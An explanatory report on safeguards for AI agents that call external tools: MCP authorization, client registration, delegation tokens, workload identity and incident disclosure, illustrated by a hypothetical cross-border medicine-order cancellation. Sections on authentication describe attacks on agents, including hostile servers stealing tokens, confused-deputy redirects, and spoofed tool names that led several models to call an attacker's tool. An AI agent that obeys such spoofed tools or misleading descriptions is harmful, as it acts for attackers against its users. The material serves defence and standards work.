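# International baselines for AI agent safety: tool authentication, action logging and cross-border incident disclosure

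## Agents, tool servers and the bodies that set standards

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. When a delivery is late, for example, an agent can look up the shipment, write to the carrier and place a new order. The tools often belong to another company, sometimes in another country. Standards bodies, governments and companies have begun to specify safeguards for exchanges between agents and tools. The main ones are authentication, establishing who or what is at the other end of a connection; logging, the automatic recording of events while a system runs; and incident disclosure, telling anyone outside the organisation that a system has caused harm, broken its controls or come close to doing so. A baseline is a minimum set of such requirements that several countries or companies accept.

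### What counts as an agent

The AI Act, the European Union's main statute on artificial intelligence, does not define an agent. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) regard this as deliberate. In their view, the legislators wrote one broad definition of an AI system so that they would not have to amend it whenever designs changed. That definition covers agents. In their account, an agent differs from other AI systems because it breaks a goal into steps, calls external tools, carries out the steps without a person approving each one, changes things outside itself and adjusts its plan to the results. Calling tools is the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

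*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test to choose the 30 products it surveyed. A system qualified only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls by itself from a general instruction, could change things on a computer as well as read them, and could adapt to new tasks. The index excluded products for a single field, such as legal analysis, so it would leave out an agent that only orders medicines, although EU law covers such an agent like any other AI system.

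### How a tool call works

The language model inside an agent produces text. It has no connection of its own to an ordering system or a database, so other software has to turn the text into an action. Nannini and colleagues note that the vast majority of agents share the same basic pattern, which runs as follows:

1. The agent software gives the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs.
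2. The model proposes a call. The proposal is a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and the values to use, such as an order number.
3. The agent software checks the proposal, in some products asks a person to approve it, and sends it to the tool server, the program that offers the function. An access token, a short-lived credential, goes with the request to show that the sender may use the server.
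4. The tool server carries out the action, often by calling further systems behind it.
5. The result returns through the agent software to the model, which proposes another call or ends the task.

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open set of rules for finding and calling the functions of tool servers, including servers that strangers wrote. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent technology. By the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed supported MCP.

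Step 3 is the last chance to stop an action before it happens, and the protocol leaves much of it to developers of the agent software. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without the user naming them. The specification adds that a human SHOULD always be able to deny a call. In technical specifications, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, whereas MUST marks a requirement for conformity. A draft of AG-UI's *Tool calls*, part of a protocol that connects agents to the applications people see, similarly says that the agent proposes actions and the application decides what to do with them.

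Agent products differ considerably in when they ask for human approval. Staufer and colleagues found some command-line agents that ask for confirmation before editing files or running commands, and some browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps such as payments. Six of the 30 products they studied, all business platforms, could start work on a trigger such as a new email and finish it without human involvement.

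### A cancelled order in three countries

In a hypothetical case, a medical supplier in Germany buys medicines for hospitals. It runs a purchasing agent on its own computers, using a language model that a US company operates. Orders go through a tool server in Singapore, whose operator passes them on to manufacturers. When given the task of clearing duplicate orders, the agent cancels a batch of orders that are not duplicates. The server confirms each cancellation, and the agent marks the job as complete. Nobody notices until a hospital runs short of medicine and has to delay treatment.

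| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| US model company | The text that went into the model and the calls that the model proposed, if it kept them | Whether anyone approved the calls, what happened to the orders, who needed the medicines |
| German supplier | The instruction, the calls and the server's replies | How the model arrived at its proposals, what the server did after each call |
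| Singapore server operator | A series of valid cancellation requests from a customer's account | The instruction behind them, and whether a person or an agent chose the orders |
| Hospital | A delivery that did not arrive | Everything before that |

Several explanations fit these facts. The model may have misread the order list, the supplier's employee may have given a careless instruction, or the agent software may have skipped an approval step. The server's description of its cancelling function may also have been wrong, or a thief may have used the supplier's access token. A different company holds the evidence for each explanation, and a company that suspects it contributed has little reason to volunteer what it holds.

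Almost all the agents in the index ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and most of their developers did not own the model they used. Every company had limited control over what happened between its agent and external tools. Staufer and colleagues conclude that, because responsibility is spread across this chain, "no single entity bears clear responsibility". They worked from public documents and correspondence with developers, so they may have missed private contracts that divide responsibility more clearly.

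EU law also divides the chain. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent runs on another company's model, the law regulates the model and the agent separately. The model's provider is responsible for the model. The agent is regulated as an AI system, with duties for its own provider, which develops or supplies it, and for its deployer, which uses it. If the German supplier built the purchasing agent itself, it is both provider and deployer. If it bought the agent, the agent's provider is another company to add to the table above, and it too has only a partial view.

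### Why each safeguard needs the others

If the Singapore operator keeps a careful log but authenticates nobody, the log might show that a program called "purchasing-agent" cancelled an order at 21:04, but an investigator could not tell who was responsible. MCP requires agent software to describe itself in every request, but any other program could send the same description.

A server that authenticates callers also needs to log the result. At 21:04 the server establishes that the caller holds a valid token from the German supplier, but unless it writes this down, it has no record once the connection closes. Digital signatures let a third party check later who sent a message, provided that at least one side has kept the message. Among the 30 agents in the index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests in this way, and Staufer and colleagues warn that without signatures it is much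 harder to prove what an agent did.

An incident report depends on both. If the supplier tells a German authority that the model misread the list, the authority needs the list, the model's proposal and the server's reply to judge whether that is true. Without them, it has only the account of a company with an interest in the event. The authority cannot assume that these records exist. Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of actions, and twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice that the user had reached a limit.

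Disclosure in turn gives companies a reason to combine their logs. Engineers can join log entries from several systems into a trace, a record with a shared identifier that lets a reader follow one task from start to end. The developers of the Model Context Protocol describe a trace that begins in the agent software, follows a call through the tool server and continues into whatever the server calls next. This works smoothly when one organisation can collect all the entries. In the medicine case, three companies under three legal systems hold the entries, and none has a reason to look for the others' entries until somebody reports the delayed treatment.

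### Which texts bind whom

Requirements for these safeguards appear in texts that differ widely in legal force. A statute binds everyone it covers, and authorities or courts can penalise breaches. The AI Act applies directly in all EU member states and also covers foreign companies that place AI systems on the EU market. But a statute usually sets an aim and leaves the technical details open. For example, it can require a system to keep logs without specifying what a log entry should look like.

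In the EU, companies can use harmonised standards to show that they comply with a law. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard in support of the law. Once the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but it then has to show for itself that the method satisfies the law. Until the standard is cited, even a complete draft does not give a company this presumption.

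This stage has been slow for the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues worked from drafts of January 2026, including prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Most of the main drafts had not yet reached public enquiry, when outsiders can read and comment on them. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. To save time, they allowed six of the most delayed drafts to go straight to publication after a favourable enquiry vote.

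International standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish jointly on information technology. Their members are national bodies, such as DIN for Germany and ANSI for the United States. An ISO/IEC standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to it. Its draft stage tells a reader how far to rely on the wording:

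- Experts in a committee first write and revise working drafts and committee drafts, which can change completely.
- A Draft International Standard (DIS) goes to all national members, who have twelve weeks to vote and comment. It passes if two thirds of the participating committee members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The committee can still make technical changes in response to comments.
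- A Final Draft International Standard (FDIS) goes to a second vote, of eight weeks, in which members accept or reject the text as it stands. Only editorial corrections follow. If the DIS passed and needs no technical changes, the committee can skip this stage.

Neither a DIS nor an FDIS is a published standard yet, so the requirements could still change. For a company that builds to one, that risk is modest with a DIS and close to nil with an FDIS.

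Engineers take part in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as individuals and make decisions by "rough consensus". It has no national members or formal votes. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after about six months and has no official standing, so the existence of a draft on agent identity is little evidence that others support it. The IETF publishes finished texts as numbered RFCs ("Requests for Comments"), some of which are standards and others only informational. RFC 9421, which ChatGPT Agent uses to sign its requests, is on the standards track. No authority enforces RFCs, but companies follow them because otherwise their software would not work with everyone else's.

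An industry protocol such as MCP has the same influence in practice, though it is set less formally. Its maintainers can issue a new version much faster than ISO can hold two ballots. This speed suits a technology that changes monthly, but it makes it harder for a law to refer to a fixed text.

In the United States, much government guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, NIST supports open protocols, researches how agents can authenticate themselves and produces voluntary guidelines, which companies are not legally required to follow.

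Voluntary pledges are weaker still. On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, including some in July, President Trump and the heads of several large technology companies announced a Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no stated consequence for a company that breaks it, and apparently no duty to publish the auditors' findings.

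The AI Act can bind the German supplier, but whether it binds the Singapore operator depends on that company's role and its business in Europe. All three companies can follow the same MCP specification or ISO/IEC standard, but neither is binding on its own. If the supplier's contract with the Singapore operator requires logs that follow a particular standard, that requirement becomes enforceable between the two companies, though the hospital and its patients still have no say in it.

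### "Super intelligence" in US documents

Since autumn 2026, US federal documents have often called AI "super intelligence" or "SI". President Trump told federal agencies to make the change in an executive order signed on 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order covers letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. SI has the same legal definition that AI already had, so the term does not imply an intellect beyond human ability, which is what "superintelligence" means elsewhere. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, and Giella found agencies using both terms on the same page.

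NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, has also changed its name. Its page is now titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre evaluates AI systems and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Its list of publications uses both terms, with the agent initiative of February 2026 under "AI" and the later key practices for incident readiness and response under "Super Intelligence".

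## How agent software and tool servers authenticate each other

When the German supplier's purchasing agent connects to the ordering server in Singapore, the server must check whose account the agent is using and whether someone with authority over that account allowed it. The supplier must check that it has reached the real ordering service. MCP sets out a long procedure for the server's check, but for the supplier's check it adds little to what a web browser does when it opens a page.

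A browser relies on the address and the web certificate. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers and other software trust, issues the certificate to whoever controls a domain name. The server uses it to prove that it answers for that name, so the supplier can be fairly confident that nobody has placed a false server in between. The certificate does not show that the operator is honest, or that the domain belongs to the company the supplier had in mind. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that tool servers SHOULD also give their name and version in each reply, but each operator writes these details and nobody verifies them.

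### Authorization is still optional

A developer can still publish an MCP server that lets anyone call its tools, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, part of the revision of 28 July 2026, makes authorization OPTIONAL, as did the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A web-based server that supports authorization SHOULD follow the published procedure, so a developer with good reason can use something else, such as a fixed key that the customer pastes into the agent software. Most of the individual checks in the procedure are MUSTs, but they apply only to those who adopt it.

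A local tool server is a program on the user's own computer that usually exchanges text with the agent software directly, without a network (the "stdio" transport). Such servers SHOULD NOT use the web procedure and instead take any credentials they need from the computer's settings. There is no distant party to authenticate, but the program runs with the same privileges as the agent software and may be able to read all the user's files. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore puts the check at installation. Agent software that offers one-click installation MUST show the complete command it is about to run, warn that the command executes code on the user's system, and wait for explicit approval. The document only recommends running the server in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network.

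### The authorization flow, step by step

The web procedure builds on OAuth 2.1, an IETF draft that updates OAuth, a method for letting one web service use an account at another without learning the password. It involves four parties, which in the medicine case are an employee of the supplier, the agent software (the "client" in OAuth documents), the tool server in Singapore, and an authorization server, which signs the employee in and issues access tokens. The Singapore operator may run the authorization server itself or use another company's.

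1. The agent software calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses with the web status code 401 and SHOULD list the permissions, or scopes, that the call needs, such as permission to cancel orders. The refusal keeps out callers without credentials, and the list lets the agent software ask for no more access than it needs.
2. The agent software fetches a short document from the tool server with the address of the authorization server. RFC 9728 defines this "protected resource metadata". As Zuplo, a company that sells software for managing programming interfaces, explains, the document must also contain the exact address that the agent software called, or the software must not use it. Without this rule, a hostile server could put the Singapore server's address in its own document. The agent software would then obtain a token for Singapore and hand it to the hostile server.
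3. The agent software fetches a second document, this time from the authorization server, with the addresses for signing in and collecting tokens. The document also gives the authorization server's official name, the issuer, which must match the address that the agent software started from. This stops one authorization server from posing as another. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the software must reject a document from attacker.example that gives honest.example as its issuer.
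4. The agent software identifies itself with a client ID. From the ID, the authorization server finds the software's name and the return addresses to which it may send the user's browser after sign-in. It must compare the return address in each request exactly with the registered ones, so that an attacker cannot alter a genuine request and have the reply sent elsewhere.
5. The employee signs in and consents. Beforehand, the agent software generates a random secret *v*, the verifier, and sends the authorization server only its hash, *c* = SHA-256(*v*). After the employee approves the request in a browser, the authorization server returns a one-time authorization code. Whoever wants to exchange the code for a token must present *v*, and the authorization server checks that its hash equals *c*. A thief who intercepts the code cannot work out *v* from *c*, so the code is useless to the thief.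 The name of this technique is PKCE, for Proof Key for Code Exchange.
6. Before sending the code anywhere, the agent software compares the issuer named in the reply with the one it recorded in step 3, following RFC 9207. This stops a mix-up attack. An agent that uses many tool servers deals with many authorization servers, and a hostile one among them may try to make the software send it a code that an honest one issued.
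7. The agent software exchanges the code for an access token. Under RFC 8707, it must name the tool server for which it wants the token, both here and in the consent request, so that the authorization server can bind the token to that server.
8. The agent software sends the token with every call. The tool server must check that the token is valid, has not expired and was meant for this server. A token stolen from the supplier's email service would fail here. If the token is genuine but does not cover cancellations, the server answers with status code 403 and the missing scopes, and the agent software can go back to the employee for wider permission.

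Some of these defences depend on what the authorization server supports. The agent software must name the intended tool server in every token request, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, this binds the token to that server only if the authorization server supports it. For the issuer check, authorization servers SHOULD include their name in the reply. If one neither includes it nor advertises that it does, the agent software proceeds without the check. The check also gives no protection if the software took the expected name from an unvalidated source. The protocol's developers expect a later revision to make the name mandatory. The rule for PKCE is stricter, and the agent software must stop if the authorization server does not advertise support for it.

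| Party | MUST, once it supports authorization | SHOULD or MAY |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Use PKCE; name the tool server in token requests; check the issuer's name when the reply contains one | Support client ID metadata documents; ask only for necessary scopes |
| Authorization server | Implement OAuth 2.1; compare return addresses exactly | Include its name in replies; issue short-lived tokens; accept dynamic registration |
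| Tool server | Publish protected-resource metadata; accept only tokens issued for it; never pass those tokens on | List the necessary scopes when it refuses a call |

The tool server's last duty matters in the medicine case because the Singapore operator forwards orders to manufacturers. Its server must obtain a separate token for each manufacturer's system. If it forwarded the supplier's token instead, the manufacturer's log might attribute the cancellation to the supplier and not show that the server was involved. The Model Context Protocol's guidance lists this among the reasons for the ban on forwarding tokens, because it makes incidents harder to investigate.

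Steps 2 and 3 also put the agent software at risk, because it follows addresses sent by an unknown tool server. A hostile server can send the address of a machine inside the software supplier's own network, such as the internal service that gives a cloud computer its credentials. The same guidance recommends that agent software running on a company's servers require encrypted connections and block private network addresses. All agent software must reject a sign-in address that is actually program code.

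*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the July changes as clarifications of established OAuth practice rather than inventions. Tabata thinks they matter more for agents because an agent may deal with servers in several organisations and keep working long after the user has left. For such work, an authorization server can issue a refresh token, which the agent software uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. The Singapore server can verify that the purchasing agent's token came from an authorization server it trusts and covers cancellations. However, the employee may have consented weeks earlier, and the token need not show who chose which orders to cancel, which is a question of agent identity and delegation.

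### Why client registration changed

An authorization server needs some information about the agent software before it can show a useful consent page. If the two companies already have a relationship, the developer or the customer can register the software in advance. But MCP's main attraction is that agent software can connect to servers its developers have never heard of.

The first method was dynamic client registration, which RFC 7591 defines. The agent software sends its name and return addresses to the authorization server and immediately receives a client ID. Carleton and Parecki, who proposed a replacement in *SEP-991* (2025), object that the authorization server has to trust whatever the software claims about itself and maintain a database that grows without limit. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* describes the same burden on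 the company's own server, where a user may connect several agent programs and each needs a separate registration with its own return address.

Dynamic registration also makes it easier to attack tool servers that sit in front of another company's service. Such a tool server often uses a single client ID with that company. Once a user has approved this ID, the company's sign-in page may store a cookie, a small file in the user's browser, so that it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker can register a program with the tool server, give the attacker's own return address, and send the user a link. If the user opens the link while the cookie is in place, the sign-in page skips the consent screen, and the tool server sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" attack because the tool server uses its own authority on behalf of the wrong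 party. The Model Context Protocol rules require such a tool server to ask for the user's consent separately for each newly registered program.

A client ID metadata document removes the need to register. The developer publishes a small file containing the software's name and permitted return addresses, and the file's web address serves as the client ID. The authorization server fetches the file, checks that the ID inside exactly matches the file's address, and accepts only the return addresses listed there. An attacker would have to control the developer's website to add another return address. The authorization server can also limit which domains it trusts. The Singapore operator, for example, could accept purchasing software from ten named companies and refuse everything else.

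Programs on a user's computer remain a weak point. They usually receive the authorization code at a "localhost" address, which refers to the computer itself. A malicious program on the same machine can present the genuine software's client ID and listen at the same address. The user and the authorization server are unlikely to notice, because the user sees the right name and the server fetches the right file. Carleton and Parecki acknowledge that dynamic registration has the same problem. They considered mutual TLS, in which both client and server present certificates, but judged it impractical for an open network because servers would have to trust an authority that certifies clients.

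In the July revision, Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* deprecates dynamic registration and recommends metadata documents for new software. Agent software that supports every method SHOULD first use any advance registration it has, then a metadata document, then dynamic registration. It must also keep each authorization server's credentials separate and never present them to another authorization server. Maintainers can remove dynamic registration no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026). The standard for metadata documents is unfinished, and Parecki and Smith (2026) published another IETF draft of it, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, in July 2026.

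### Central control by an employer

Normally, each employee decides which agent software may access which tool server. Employers may not want this, especially when the server belongs to another organisation. The Agentic AI Foundation says that asking each user for consent is the wrong model for business use, and that administrators should manage access to outside applications centrally.

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension for this purpose. It relies on the employer's identity provider, the service through which staff sign in to email and other work systems. If the German supplier used it, the employee would sign in once in the morning. The agent software would then request access to the Singapore server from the identity provider, which would check the supplier's policy. That policy might require, for example, that the employee belong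 to the purchasing department. If the policy allowed access, the provider would sign a short-lived statement that this user may reach this server through this software. The Singapore authorization server would verify the signature and issue an ordinary access token without a consent screen.

The supplier can then withdraw an employee's access in one place and keep a record of every grant. A tool server that checks only a token's signature and expiry date would still accept tokens issued before the withdrawal until they expired, which is one reason to keep tokens short-lived. The companies also have to prepare for this arrangement, because the Singapore authorization server must be configured to trust the supplier's identity provider.

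The extension is off by default, and the signed statement follows an IETF draft rather than a finished standard. WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, describes the extension as stable and lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among its adopters. It also says that Claude supports the extension for Datadog, Notion and Slack.

### How live servers perform

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the first large measurement of these checks and predates the July revision. The team searched for traces of MCP on FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected systems. They sent the protocol's opening message to each of the 28,715 candidates they found, and 7,973 answered as live MCP servers. Two researchers examined 100 of these by hand and found one false match.

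Of the live servers, 3,233 (41%) had no authentication, 2,312 used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth. Most of the sampled open servers were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database, including names, telephone numbers and addresses.

Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration, which let the researchers test them without registering by hand at each one. They excluded 387 duplicates, 32 servers that required no authentication and seven that behaved abnormally. They could not test another 573, more than half of them because of corporate access controls. This left 119 servers. For each, they recorded a sign-in from a coding assistant, looked for missing protections and sent altered requests to see whether the server accepted them. They used their own accounts, stopped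 before reaching real users' data, and checked each alert from their software by hand.

All 119 servers had at least one flaw. Zhou and colleagues report 325 confirmed flaws in total, although their counts for the nine types add up to 335.

| Flaw | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register agent software with any return address | 114 |
| PKCE is missing, or an attacker can weaken it | 81 |
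| The consent page does not show the return address | 72 |
| The server accepts a return address other than the registered one | 28 |
| The server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| PKCE covers sign-in to the tool server but not to the service behind it | 12 |
| An attacker can change a return address hidden in data that passes between two sign-in systems | 7 |
| An authorization code works more than once | 6 |
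| The value that links a reply to its request is missing or predictable | 3 |

One affected server gives coding agents access to a company's error reports. An attacker could register a program there with their own return address, then send a victim a link to the server's genuine sign-in page. If the victim signed in and approved, the authorization code would go to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token and take over the victim's session. PKCE would not help, because the attacker started the request and so knows the verifier. The victim still has to click the link and approve, but in 72 cases the consent page would not have shown where the code was going.

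The figure of 114 needs careful interpretation because software using open dynamic registration is supposed to state its own return address, so the most common "flaw" is close to how the mechanism normally works. The figure is a strong argument for replacing dynamic registration but weaker evidence of careless programming. Making PKCE optional, by contrast, breaks an explicit rule. The 119 servers were selected because they offered dynamic registration and could be tested from outside, so the results may not hold for OAuth servers that require advance registration or sit behind corporate controls.

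Zhou and colleagues reported the confirmed flaws with practical impact to the vendors. Several vendors acknowledged or confirmed the reports, and nine vulnerabilities received CVE identifiers, which are reference numbers in a public catalogue of security flaws. Seven of the nine concerned open registration. The researchers attribute many of the problems to the pace of change in MCP. Its first version, in November 2024, had no authentication requirements for remote servers. The specification added OAuth 2.1 in March 2025, protected-resource metadata and tokens for a single server in June, and a preference for client ID metadata documents in November. The researchers suggest that many developers built just enough for connections to work and left out the security checks.

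Later measurements also found many open servers, though each sampled a different population. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers did not use OAuth. Some used fixed tokens that were empty or easy to guess. In a wider pool of 640 servers, 687 tools advertised the ability to run operating-system commands without requiring credentials. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports no open servers behind the gateway of Smithery, a hosting platform, because the gateway requires a token for every server. Among servers hosted elsewhere, 35% were open, but that was only seven servers. If the pattern holds more widely, a few hosting companies could improve security faster than thousands of individual developers.

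The July revision has spread slowly among servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced on release day that support was coming to Claude products. Developers were then downloading MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 endpoints at random from the official MCP registry, a public directory of tool servers, and contacted them in October and again in November. In October, 127 showed support for the July revision, and in November 149 did. Another 400 showed only older revisions in November, 275 refused to answer without credentials, and the rest were unreachable or gave unclear replies. Some of the servers that refused may also support the new revision.

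Of the 523 endpoints that still accepted the older opening message in November, 120 replied with a protocol revision from March 2025 or earlier, which predates the requirements for protected-resource metadata and single-server tokens. Wang and colleagues did not call any tools, so an endpoint that replied to their first message may still have required a token for tool calls.

### Authenticated servers that deceive or change

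A dishonest tool server can complete every step of the flow, because a criminal can also obtain a certificate and run an authorization server. The flow protects the supplier's credentials from such a server better than it protects the supplier's orders.

A model may also pick a tool from the wrong server. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) gave five models access to both a legitimate server and an attacker's server, and tested twelve combinations of name, description and inputs for the attacker's tool. When that tool copied the real one's name, had a description that matched the task and took compatible inputs, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often called it. Claude Sonnet 5 more often asked the user to clarify, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did both. A description that claimed special authority could cause the same error even when the tool had a different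 name.

This controlled experiment used a task of fetching and storing data, so it does not show how often such errors happen in ordinary use. It does identify a gap in MCP, which requires tool names to be unique within one server but not across all the servers an agent uses. If the purchasing agent also connected to a price-comparison server with its own "cancel_order" tool, both tools could appear in the model's list, and the name alone would not show which company provided each. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend that agent software bind every tool to a verified provider instead of relying on the model to tell them apart.

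A server can also change after the supplier has approved it. *Why MCP security is different*, by the security consultant Christian Schneider, points out that the operator of a remote server can rewrite a tool's description at any time. A local server's package changes only when the user installs an update. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, MCP has no built-in way for agent software to verify that a tool has not changed since the user approved it.

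*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry. For about 41% of them, a description or web address had changed while the identifiers stayed the same. For 370 servers, the connection listed under the same registry name now led to a different host. Agent software that already had the server installed received no warning.

Most of these changes may have been innocent. Kraishan's automatic scanner found serious code weaknesses more often in servers with silent changes, but only 56% of the findings Kraishan checked by hand were correct. Honest developers also revise their tools often. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which follows tools across successive versions, developers had modified 33% of the original tools by the latest version and withdrawn another 22%. If agent software asked for approval at every change, it would interrupt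 users so often that many would probably approve without reading.

Registries could help by keeping a history of tool definitions. The official MCP registry records a server's description, packages and web addresses, but not its tool definitions, so nobody can use it to find out when a tool changed. If it stored each definition with the operator's digital signature, agent software could compare the tools a server offers today with those the company approved. Without such a registry, the agent software can store a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, of each approved definition. *MCP-38* recommends both measures, along with a public log of changes that nobody can edit afterwards. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), an 89-day study of registry entries, supports tying an approval to the exact text and rechecking every server periodically, because rechecking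 mainly servers with a history of changes misses too many changes on the others.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) examines signed releases of local servers. The signature lets the agent software verify that a package came from its publisher and that nobody has altered it, which is less than many users may assume. If the publisher hid a harmful routine in the package, or included another developer's compromised component, the signature covers that code as well. Protection is even weaker with a remote server because the agent software never receives the program and can check only the description.

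In the medicine case, suppose the supplier had stored a hash of the tool definition that the Singapore server gave for cancelling orders. If the operator changed the description from "cancels one order" to "cancels an order and all related orders", the hash would no longer match, and the agent software could wait for an employee to read the new text. But if the operator changed only the program behind the tool, the web address, certificate, token and hash would all still pass their checks. The supplier could discover the change only by comparing what the agent asked for with what happened to the orders.

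## Identifying an agent and the authority it carries

The Singapore server can tell from a valid access token which customer's account a request may use, but it may not be able to tell who is using the account. The employee who signed in, the purchasing agent, and a second agent that the purchasing agent engaged for part of the job could all present the same token.

The client ID adds some detail by identifying the agent software. But if the ID is the address of a metadata document, every copy of that software shares it, and the server still cannot determine whether a person or a model chose the order. Many companies provide even less information. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes how people commonly give their own credentials to agents, which then appear to be those people. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 standards, laws, papers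 and industry reports, cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. The survey comes from Gravitee, which has an interest in the result because it sells software for managing such connections.

### A delegation in three steps

Suppose the employee asks the purchasing agent to clear duplicates from this week's orders. The purchasing agent uses a sub-agent, a duplicate checker, to compare the orders and return a list. The checker needs to read orders but not cancel them.

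Under impersonation, the employee's token simply passes from one to the next. Under on-behalf-of delegation, each agent receives a token of its own through OAuth token exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in 2020. It could work as follows:

1. The purchasing agent sends the authorization server its own credential, the employee's token and a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The authorization server decides whether this agent may act for this employee. If so, it issues a new token with two separate fields. The "sub" field (for subject) names the employee, and the "act" field (for actor) names the purchasing agent.
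3. Before engaging the checker, the purchasing agent requests a third token, presenting its own token and the checker's credential. It hands the checker only this token, which carries fewer permissions.
4. The Singapore server reads the names and permissions in the token before it acts, and can copy them into its log.

| Who calls the server | Token under impersonation | Token under on-behalf-of delegation | Permissions it should carry |
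|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Subject: employee | Subject: employee | Read, place and cancel all the supplier's orders |
| Purchasing agent | Subject: employee | Subject: employee; actor: purchasing agent | Read and cancel this week's orders |
| Duplicate checker | Subject: employee | Subject: employee; actor: duplicate checker; earlier actor: purchasing agent | Read this week's orders |

The last column follows the principle of scope attenuation, under which each delegation may narrow the set of permitted actions but never widen it. If *E*, *A* and *C* are the permissions of the employee, the agent and the checker, then *C* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *E*. Under impersonation all three sets are equal, so a checker that misunderstood its task could cancel orders, and the log would attribute the cancellations to the employee. If the checker used its own token, its cancellation requests would be refused.

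Token exchange does not guarantee this result. RFC 8693 leaves the choice of permissions to the authorization server's policy. It also treats the names of earlier actors as informational only, so the Singapore server would base its decision on the subject and the current actor. Only the authorization server signs the token, so if its records are wrong, the chain of names in the token is wrong too, with no signature from either agent to correct it.

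Narrowing an agent's authority also does not prevent mistakes within that authority. If the checker returned a faulty list, the purchasing agent could still cancel every order on it. A finer permission might help. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that could limit a token to specific order numbers instead of allowing cancellations in general. But somebody would have to choose the order numbers first, and if the employee has to do it, the agent saves much less work. Frequent requests for approval also lead to what NIST calls "consent fatigue".

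### Proving which program is running

The actor field is only useful if the authorization server can establish which program requested the token. If the purchasing agent proves its identity with a fixed key in a settings file, anyone who copies the file can pose as the agent. Workload identity instead gives a running program, or workload, a short-lived credential based on what the program is and where it runs.

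The most mature version is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open framework that companies already use for ordinary cloud software. It gives each program a name within an organisation's "trust domain", such as supplier.example/purchasing-agent. SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, runs on each machine. When a program requests its credential, SPIRE checks properties such as the program's user account and the fingerprint of its software package against the registered values. Another program on the same machine therefore cannot get the agent's credential just by asking for it.

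Two programs with SPIFFE certificates can authenticate each other through mutual TLS, but only over a direct connection. If the purchasing agent's request passes through a gateway, the server behind it receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group is developing proof tokens to carry the original identity past the gateway. The calling program signs details of each request, including its address and time, with a private key. Servers behind the gateway can check the signature, and a thief who copies the token cannot use it for another request.

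Several proposals apply these methods to agents. AIMS, an individual Internet-Draft submitted to the WIMSE group, combines SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth and adds credentials that tie an agent to its human or corporate owner. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

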